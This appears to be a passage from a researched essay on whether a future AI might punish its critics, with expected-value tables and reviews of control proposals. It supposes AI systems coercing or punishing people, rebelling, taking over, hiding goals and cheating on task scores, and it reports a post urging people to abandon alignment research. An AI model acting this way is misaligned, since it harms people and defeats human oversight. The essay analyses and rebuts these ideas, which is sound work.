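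Resentment of critics is another possible motive. An AI enthusiast who is tired of hearing that the technology is worthless or evil may enjoy imagining the critics breaking rocks in a camp. The enthusiast would then be attributing their own desire for revenge to a machine. This motive, too, is inferred from how the threat sounds. Showing it would take evidence, such as a finding that people make the threat more often after losing an argument with a critic of AI.

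### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm funds AI companies, made a much more serious accusation against AI's opponents in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths were "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that people had stopped from being built.

Suppose AI would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people a day. A campaign that delays the treatment by a year would then lead to 365,000 deaths. On this view, the campaigners are responsible for those deaths, just as they would be if they had hidden an existing medicine.

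Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and a campaigner who wants to delay AI to make it safer is trying to prevent deaths. She may be wrong about the effects of a delay, but at worst that would make her reckless. If she still counts as a murderer, then so do the people who opposed a delay, should AI kill people because its makers were in a hurry. The accusation therefore depends on a forecast of whether a delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, and the two sides disagree about that forecast.

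Andreessen did not call for anyone to be punished, and his manifesto describes its enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people. But societies punish murderers, so a vengeful AI or a human ruler could cite the argument as a reason to treat opposition as a crime. Andreessen may sincerely believe the argument, though he has a financial interest in fewer restrictions on AI.

### Pressure to accept AI as inevitable

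Some critics think the threat helps persuade people that they have no choice about AI. In *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, September 2026), Albert Burneko argues that people in the AI industry want the public to stop asking whether to build the technology and ask only how. He sees the basilisk as an extreme case of this, because people who accept it treat the future as settled and try to adapt to it, when they could decide together not to build such a machine.

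In Roko's post, the AI punishes people who donated too little, but in Burneko's essay it punishes people who tried to prevent it or refused to help develop it. This change makes opponents the main targets, and retellings like this may be one way the basilisk became a story about punishing critics.

The basilisk's threat has a purpose only if people can make the AI arrive sooner, and if they can do that, they may also be able to delay or stop it. The basilisk is therefore not strictly an argument that AI is inevitable. Burneko's criticism applies better to the looser warning that AI is coming anyway, so everyone should be on good terms with it. That warning discourages opposition because someone who accepts it sees a risk in resisting and no possible benefit.

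Burneko suggests that industry insiders who warn of disaster are partly marketing their products and partly enjoying their own importance. Burneko's evidence is that most of them keep working on AI. That is fair evidence that their actions conflict with their words, but it doesn't show why, and Burneko allows that they may believe what they say. One of the two Anthropic engineers whose posts prompted the essay had also left the company.

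The claim that insiders overwhelmingly do not want AI slowed also looks too strong. The Blaze reported the same month that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all agreed it was time to pace its development. But they did not propose stopping, so they may still think more powerful AI is inevitable.

The threat could be real even if everyone who makes it had a bad motive. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A bad motive is a reason to check someone's evidence instead of trusting their word. Psychological explanations for the belief don't show that it is false either. Someone who got the idea of a vengeful AI from Ellison may have no good reason to believe it, but whether it is true depends on how AI systems turn out.

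### Harm to people who believe it

The belief has frightened some people badly, though it is unclear how many. Roko wrote in his original post that one person at the Singularity Institute had worried about this kind of punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky said he banned the post partly to prevent nightmares. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* reported that, according to Yudkowsky, several forum members had suffered nightmares and come close to a breakdown.

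These accounts are second-hand and don't name the sufferers, so they can't establish whether there was one case or ten. Singler mentions "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. About 340 respondents to the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers may have felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though most presumably felt something much milder than terror. But the survey may have missed the people who suffered most, since anyone who couldn't sleep because of an idea on the forum had a good reason to stop visiting.

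More recently, psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions involve AI. In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found common themes in reported cases. People believed that they had undergone a spiritual awakening or had a special mission, that a chatbot was sentient or godlike, or that it loved them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a god might come to fear its judgement, but fear of punishment for opposing AI is not among the themes in the paper.

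News stories have also connected the basilisk with the Zizians, a small American group. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group with murder. The group grew out of the same rationalist community as LessWrong, so its members could easily have come across the basilisk, but that doesn't show that fear of a vengeful AI led to any of the killings. The group had other strong beliefs, including militant veganism.

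## Should the threat change what anyone does?

The possibility that a future AI will punish its opponents is a poor reason to support AI or to stop criticising it. A future AI might also punish the people who built it, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Someone confident that AI would be vengeful usually has a reason to try to prevent it.

### The case for giving in

Suppose a critic of AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a future AI will torture its old opponents, and that the torture would be as bad as losing a billion good days. Her expected loss from criticising AI is then equivalent to 1,000 good days. If becoming a supporter would be only as bad as losing 10, it seems she should switch.

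*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument in earnest. It argues that none of the usual objections to the basilisk is decisive, and concludes that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the threat would speed up AI. It suggests that those who couldn't bring themselves to do that could resign from alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the right goals, and that people without technical skills could undermine efforts to warn the public about superintelligence.

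The argument resembles Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the wager combines a table of rewards, a probability above zero that God exists, and the rule that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In the wager, heaven is infinitely good, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite sacrifice.

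An AI could presumably do only finite harm, so Pascal's mugging is a closer match. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. That makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, an expected profit of 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

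*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the mugging as a threat of astronomical punishment against an AI. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips unless an AI that wants paperclips makes a small payment. An AI that took tiny probabilities seriously enough would pay. By the same reasoning, a critic could tell a vengeful AI that something even more powerful will punish it for hurting people. If a remote chance of enormous harm gives the critic a reason to support AI, it also gives the AI a reason to leave her alone. The paper suggests, however, that an AI might change its own goals to make itself immune to such threats.

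One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a terrible outcome matters only if it is likely enough. That is true, but the objection sets no threshold, and people sensibly insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. A more serious problem is that the argument covers only one kind of vengeful AI.

### Rival AIs

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal that an imam could reason the same way. Other critics have invented gods who would punish anyone who took Pascal's advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes the "Professor's God", who rewards people who stay humbly sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest.

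An AI might likewise despise people who flattered it out of fear. It might resent the engineers who built it recklessly, or the companies that exploited it. In Roth's (2022) short story in *Roko's Wager*, the basilisk takes revenge on the developers who brought it into a "world of boredom and pain", not on the people who tried to stop them.

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan gives heaven an enormous but finite value and adds a god who saves only sceptics. The same method works for AI. A future AI might punish its opponents, its supporters, or nobody. The table shows how many good days the critic gains or loses in each case, assuming an AI that punishes opponents forgives those who change sides.

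| | AI that punishes opponents | AI that punishes supporters | AI that punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps criticising AI | −1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| She becomes a supporter | −10 | −1,000,000,010 | −10 |

What she should do depends on the probabilities of the two vengeful AIs:

| Chance of an AI that punishes opponents | Chance of an AI that punishes supporters | Expected loss as a critic | Expected loss as a supporter | Better choice |
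|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | Support |
| 3 in a million | 1 in a million | 3,000 | 1,010 | Support |
| 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 2,000 | 2,010 | Criticise |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1,000 | 3,010 | Criticise |

The original argument is the top row, which leaves out the AI that punishes supporters. Once both are possible, becoming a supporter is better only if

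(chance of punishment for opposing) − (chance of punishment for supporting) > 10 / 1,000,000,000.

The right-hand side is one in 100 million, and nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. Assuming a worse punishment only makes the right-hand side smaller, so the advice depends almost entirely on which of the two unknown chances is larger.

Keeping out of the argument altogether would protect the critic from punishment by both of these AIs, but not by Roko's AI, which would punish people who knew about it and did nothing.

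### Are the rivals equally likely?

Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others, for instance because a long tradition supports them or because they are simpler. A commenter on *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* similarly pointed out that future AIs will not be a random sample of all possible minds, so what matters is which AIs people are likely to build.

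That objection is fair, but *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* gives a reason to think an AI would be more likely to punish its opponents than its creators. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI pursuing it exists, so an AI has an obvious reason to want people to help create it and no similar reason to want them to get in the way. Punishing its creators would seem arbitrary by comparison.

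But an AI can want help without punishing those who refused it. Punishment can help an AI get built sooner only if people can predict it, and at present they can't. If the AI acts out of resentment, its makers may be in more danger than its critics, because the makers are the ones who could have mistreated it. There are arguments on both sides, but none gives a probability, so a critic can doubt that the two chances are equal without knowing which is larger.

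The LessWrong post also discusses the possibility that many future AIs will compete for influence over people, each threatening anyone who obeys another. It answers that AIs clever enough to make such threats should be clever enough to agree among themselves. Perhaps they would, but a person who wanted to obey would then have to work out what they had agreed.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to one remote possibility and away from equally remote ones that favor refusing. For all Pascal knows, a stranger might give him quadrillions of happy days for keeping his wallet. They argue that these possibilities cancel out, so Pascal can ignore them. Yudkowsky, who named the problem, did not think that rival possibilities solved it.

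Hiller and Hasan accept that some small risks matter. One car journey has only a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions, but an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. Checking whether the chances cancel also separates the basilisk from more ordinary worries about AI. A small chance that a badly tested system will cause a disaster deserves attention because better testing makes the disaster less likely, while there is no comparable evidence that praising AI makes anyone safer.

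They also think that the mugger's request is evidence against his story, since a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. Similarly, a superintelligence seems unlikely to need a novelist's approval. This argument is weaker against Roko's AI, which needs people to help create it.

### If everyone gives in

Suppose a vengeful AI can exist only if at least 60 of 100 engineers help build it. Each engineer who helps loses 10 units of well-being. If the AI is built, it takes 100 units from each engineer who refused.

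| | 59 or fewer others help | 60 or more others help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10 | −10 |
| She refuses | 0 | −100 |

If nobody helps, nobody loses anything, so no engineer has a reason to start. Once all 100 are helping, each loses 10 but keeps going, because she would lose 100 if she alone refused. They would all be better off if none of them helped, but they can still end up helping out of fear. An engineer does better by helping if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that 60 others will help.

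An engineer's choice decides whether the AI exists only when exactly 59 others help. Even then she does better by refusing, because there will be no AI to punish her. She therefore has a reason to help only if she thinks the others may build it without her. The engineers would also have to choose to build an AI that punishes engineers, rather than another kind or none.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) finds that the same structure can arise when two companies decide whether to let AI design its own successors. He imagines two tenants with separate flats in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would risk lighting one if they lived there alone. If one tenant is already lighting candles, however, a flammable house will burn down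 whatever the other does, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks this would be a crazy situation to end up in, and that the most likely cause is habit. The tenants may have got used to small, harmless candles and carried on when the shops began selling only big ones.

People often describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that this is wrong if disaster is likely enough. Let *W* be how good winning the race would be, and *D* how bad a disaster would be. If the other side has stopped, it is better to stop as well when

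chance of disaster > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above it, neither side would want to break an agreement to stop as long as it was sure the other was keeping it. It is hard to be sure, since each side would need a way to check what the other was doing.

### Trying to prevent a vengeful AI

Anyone who expects AGI to be vengeful has a reason to prevent it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will build an AI that punishes 100 million opponents. A campaigner who lowers that chance by one in a million saves 100 people from punishment on average, but takes on about a 50 per cent chance of being punished herself. Even if she cares about each stranger only 1 per cent as much as about herself, saving them matters twice as much to her as her own risk.

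This reason fails if she cares only about herself, because her campaign then puts her in danger and does almost nothing for her. It also fails if the AI will arrive whatever she does. But in that case her help would make no difference either, and she could hope to gain only mercy by helping. Her decision would then depend on whether she thinks the AI would reward her for giving in, and on whether she is willing to be someone who gives in to blackmail.

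In other cases, she should oppose some AI systems and not others. If only certain designs would be vengeful, she has a reason to stop those designs and perhaps to help build a safer one. Stopping a careful developer could make matters worse if it let a reckless one build AI first. If vengeance is only a remote possibility, she should weigh it against the good AI might do, such as curing diseases.

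### Courtesy and costlier precautions

Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day and spends two extra seconds on each to be polite uses about four hours a year. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so giving one up to work on something else redirects 500 times as many hours. If we measure the sacrifice in hours, the inequality for rival AIs implies that the gap between the two probabilities must be 500 times as large to justify the career change as to justify the politeness.

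Courtesy is also unlikely to offend a rival AI, since even one that despised flattery would hardly object to "please". The people who told pollsters that they were polite in case of an uprising are therefore doing themselves little harm. But the same wager would justify giving up any amount of money or time if the imagined punishment were big enough. Someone who says "please" because of the wager has no clear reason to refuse these larger sacrifices, so it is better to be polite for some other reason.

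Leaving alignment research to appease an AI could easily backfire. If the research makes a hostile AI less likely, quitting makes one more likely, which is worse for the researcher and everyone else. The commenter who questioned the LessWrong post also said that most people who study these dangers think AI is more likely to kill people than to torture them, and past support wouldn't protect anyone from being killed.

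Thinking about the threat can do harm too. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators get a new user about once a month who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other members used to explain why there was no need to worry, and the user would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. Someone can always invent another special case, so trying to refute them all is not an easy way to feel safe.

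Silence makes more sense when the possible punisher is a government. A critic living under a dictatorship knows that it has police and has jailed people for what they said, so her fear doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million chance. But she has to worry about what the government wants, and being polite to its chatbot won't protect her if she criticises the country's leader.

### What public debate would lose

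An AI or a government with good records could still find what critics said before they fell silent. Meanwhile, other people lose the benefit of their criticism. An engineer who keeps quiet about a fault leaves her colleagues to discover it after the product is on sale. A school board that hears only from companies selling chatbots can't judge whether its pupils need them.

Silence also misleads people about what others think. *What if we just didn't build AGI* suggests that everyone may privately believe it is madness to race towards AGI without solid safety guarantees, but nobody wants to be the one who urges caution. It attributes this to a culture in which questioning AGI looks like opposing progress. Fear of a vengeful AI, which the paper doesn't mention, could also keep people quiet.

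In the example with 100 engineers, suppose that 70 would prefer to refuse but only 10 say so. The others may assume that 90 will help, and some of the 70 may then help because they are afraid of being left out. If 30 of those 70 do, they can build the AI with the 30 who were willing from the start, even though most of the engineers never wanted it. If all 70 had spoken up, each would have known that the project had too few helpers.

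Nobody seems to have measured how many people censor themselves because they fear a future AI. Many critics speak openly, so the number is probably small.

### Decency without fear

People have better reasons than fear to treat AI systems decently. Some future systems may be able to suffer, and a person who enjoys tormenting a chatbot may be practising habits that she will later use on people. Unlike fear, these reasons would still apply if the AI could never retaliate. Fear is a reason to please only powerful systems, while concern about suffering matters most for weak ones that couldn't defend themselves.

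People can treat AI systems decently without supporting AI. A person can oppose breeding animals for laboratories and still want handlers to be gentle with the animals already there. Similarly, a campaigner against superintelligence can object to cruelty towards existing AI systems.

### Making cooperation pay

Some researchers are working on ways to give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to prefer a modest but reliable payment to a gamble on a huge one, and then paying them for their work. Even an AI with the wrong goals would then have something to lose by rebelling, because it could spend its wages on those goals.

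In the paper's main example, the value that an AI places on *w* dollars is

value = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This value rises quickly at first and can never exceed 1. The AI would therefore prefer a certain $40 (worth 0.33) to a 50 per cent chance of $100 (worth 0.32). Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it practically everything, which makes rebelling worth 0.5. If it also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promised, cooperating is worth 0.51 times the value of the payment, so a payment of about $394 would make cooperating better. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe even if it were sure of being paid, and about 98 per cent of it if it saw only a 51 per cent chance of payment.

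Developers could also give an AI other things it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If an AI mainly wanted high scores on its tasks, for example, developers could simply give it those scores, and it would have less reason to cheat. The plan could fail if the AI was hiding more ambitious goals or didn't believe the developers' promise. The AI might also stop trying so hard once it had what it wanted.

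Penalties can also give an AI a reason to cooperate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical superintelligence that cares nothing for people but needs zinc that they own. If a government can take back stolen zinc and impose a penalty, the AI does better by buying the zinc than by stealing it.

None of these arrangements depends on who supported AI in the past. The AI compares what it will get by cooperating from now on with what it will get by rebelling or stealing, and a petition somebody signed ten years earlier changes neither. The only part of people's past that matters is their record of keeping promises, so a critic of AI who kept her agreements would be a better partner for it than an enthusiast who broke them. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers build up a long record of paying what they owe, because an AI that doubts it will get its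 wages has less reason to cooperate.

The arrangements work only while rebellion or theft might fail. If an AI is 99 per cent sure that it can take over, a wage will satisfy it only if it is even more sure that people will pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals with less powerful AIs first, and paying them to reveal any wrong goals they have and to help make their successors safe.
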